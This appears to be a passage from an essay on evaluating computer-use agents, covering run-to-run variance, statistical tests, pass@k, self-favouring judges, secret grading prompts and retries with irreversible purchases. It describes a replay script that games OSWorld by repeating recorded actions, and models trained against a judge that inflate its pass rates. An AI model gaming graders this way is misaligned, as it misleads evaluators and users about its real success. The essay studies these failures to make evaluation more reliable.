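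Results can vary widely between runs, even when scripts grade them. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3 with GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. About 78% of tasks succeeded at least once, but only about 36% succeeded all ten times. A judge that selects among runs could make a difference on the roughly 42% of tasks that succeeded in some runs but not all.

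Some of this variation comes from unclear instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scripts checked, the agent's success on one attempt rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. With the original instructions and up to five retries, it reached only 64.5%, even though it received accurate pass-or-fail feedback from the scripts. For the model Kimi 2.5, retries helped more than clearer instructions (62.3% against 55.5%). A retry can therefore succeed because the agent interprets the instructions differently, and a judge choosing between attempts can't reliably identify the right interpretation unless it is given the intended meaning.

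The comparison should use the same tasks with and without selection. McNemar's test, which the reliability study uses to compare settings, compares how many tasks changed in each direction. In the invented example, the selected run might succeed on 42 tasks where the single attempt failed, and fail on 18 where the single attempt succeeded. The test statistic is (42 − 18)² / (42 + 18) = 9.6, with a p-value of about 0.002. This is good evidence of a real gain, provided the grader is independent.

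Error margins also need to account for more than variation between repeated runs. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, simulated evaluations of phone agents and checked how often a supposed 95% interval contained the true score. Intervals that accounted only for variation between runs contained it 17% of the time. This rose to 56% when the intervals also accounted for changes in the phone's data and appearance, and to 95% when they accounted for the choice of tasks as well. For best-of-N selection, the evaluator should again resample whole tasks, keeping all N runs of each task together.

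### Why pass@k isn't what a user receives

D'Oro and colleagues wrote a script of about one megabyte that attempts OSWorld tasks without looking at the screen. For each task, it repeats the clicks and keystrokes recorded from a successful run by Claude Opus 4.6. The script scored 71.1%, and Claude scored 70.6%. On part of MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, a similar script that repeated Gemini 3 Pro's recorded actions scored 41.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.7%.

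The trick works because every task starts from the same saved state. If the computer also responds identically each time, the script can replay a successful recording on every task that at least one of the k original runs solved, so its expected score equals the original agent's pass@k. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, both are 1 − (1 − p)^k on that task. Real software isn't perfectly repeatable, so the match is only approximate.

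The script also relies on the benchmark's grader to identify the successful recordings. A user has no such grader, and their files and windows won't match the recording. When D'Oro and colleagues varied the data, appearance and starting screen in their DigiWorld benchmark, the script's score fell to 6.9%, while Claude scored 45.7%.

They call pass@k inappropriate for computer use because each run changes the state of the machine and the user needs a single attempt to work. I agree that it shouldn't be the headline score. It is still useful in the recovered-gain formula as the score for the best possible pick, as long as an independent grader judges the runs, because a fallible grader's errors alone can push pass@k close to 100%.

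### Changing one judge at a time

An evaluator can swap the grading judge while keeping the submitted runs fixed, or swap the selecting judge while keeping the grader and the pool of runs fixed. Doing both with two judges, A and B, gives a table like this invented one:

| | Graded by A | Graded by B | Independent grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs selected by A | 88% | 78% | 69% |
| Runs selected by B | 80% | 86% | 70% |

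Judge A scores its own selections 10 points higher than B does, but scores B's selections 6 points lower than B does. If the judges differed only in leniency, A's scores would be higher in both rows by about the same amount. The difference between +10 and −6 is 16 points, which is the combined advantage the two judges give their own selections, or about 8 points each on average.

The last column is still necessary because swapping A and B can't reveal the mistakes they share. The score is 80% when A grades B's selections and 78% when B grades A's. Both scores are about 10 points too high, even though they are close to each other.

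Zhou found shared mistakes of this kind after training a small model against its own verdicts on mathematics problems. Two judges that had taken no part in the training passed more of the model's wrong answers afterwards. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. When Zhou trained a model with correct answers as the reward instead of the judge's verdicts, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed, which shows that training against the judge caused the inflation.

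For best-of-N selection, these swaps take fairly little compute because the runs already exist. A retry loop that gives the agent the judge's criticism has to run again with each new selecting judge, since a different judge would have changed what the agent did next.

### Keeping the grading prompt away from developers

Developers can also tune an agent to a grader without meaning to. Browser Use's *our browser agent evaluation system* describes a pipeline that evaluates every proposed code change and proposes explanations when the score changes. If a later evaluation confirms a fix, the developers merge it. This is sensible engineering, but over hundreds of changes it favors whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake, much as training on a judge's rewards does.

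Developers who know the grading prompt can do this faster. If the judge's instructions are to trust the final answer on points the screenshots don't show, developers may find that longer and more confident answers score better. Someone outside the development team should therefore hold the final grader's prompt and keep it from the developers.

The argument against keeping the judge secret is that nobody can reproduce its scores, and Zunic recommends publishing the judge with the dataset. Using two judges avoids most of the conflict between secrecy and reproducibility. Developers can work with a public one, while an outside evaluator can keep the other private for the final score and publish its prompt after submissions close. The evaluator should also limit the number of submissions, because someone who can submit every day can learn what passes without reading the prompt.

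### Should retries count at all?

Developers have a good reason to include retries in the score. If the agent they sell checks its answer and tries again, the checking is part of the product, and scoring only the first attempt would leave it out. The gains in the previous section also show that self-checking can improve real success, even when the agent's own model does the checking.

That argument justifies counting the retries, but not letting the same judge grade the result. The user receives the submitted work, and a wrong booking is still wrong if the validator accepted it. The argument also depends on the product using the same settings as the benchmark. If the product stops after two attempts, a score measured with ten attempts doesn't show how well it performs.

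### Cost and actions that can't be undone

Best-of-N selection always requires N runs plus the judging. A retry loop usually stops before its maximum number of attempts, K. If the judge accepts each attempt with probability a, the loop makes [1 − (1 − a)^K] / a attempts on average, or about 1.7 in the earlier example, where a = 0.6 and K = 10. A lenient judge lowers this average by accepting bad work, so the report should give the average beside the independently graded success rate.

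Some leaderboards already report costs. Princeton's leaderboard for *Online-Mind2Web* lists the total model cost beside accuracy, with the range across repeated runs where there are any. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) also gives the time per task. On the company's own benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 81.3 out of 100 at $1.92 and 14.3 minutes per task, while Browser Use's BU fast scored 72.9 at 11 cents and 9.2 minutes. Ten runs of BU fast would cost $1.10 before judging, so it would also be fair to compare several of its runs with one of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Whether selecting the best of those runs could close the gap depends on how much of the possible gain the judge recovers. Ten runs in a row would also take about an hour and a half, which many users wouldn't accept.

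When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, repeating it is a bigger problem than the money and time spent on another attempt. Suppose the agent's task is to order the Smart Folio, an iPad cover, and the judge wrongly rejects a completed order. The agent tries again and buys a second one. In a benchmark that resets the machine between attempts, the wrong rejection only leads to an extra attempt, but a real user would have bought two covers.

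Best-of-N selection is worse, because five complete runs place five orders before the judge chooses one. The system could make the runs on copies of the machine and repeat only the chosen run for real, but the repeat may fail if the website has changed, and copying the machine doesn't prevent duplicate orders if the runs reach a real shop. It is safer for the agent to stop at the payment page and submit the order once, after the judge has checked it.

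Evaluators should score these tasks without resetting the accounts or the machine between attempts, and the grader should check the final state for duplicates and other side effects. If that isn't possible, they should report these tasks separately, with one attempt each.
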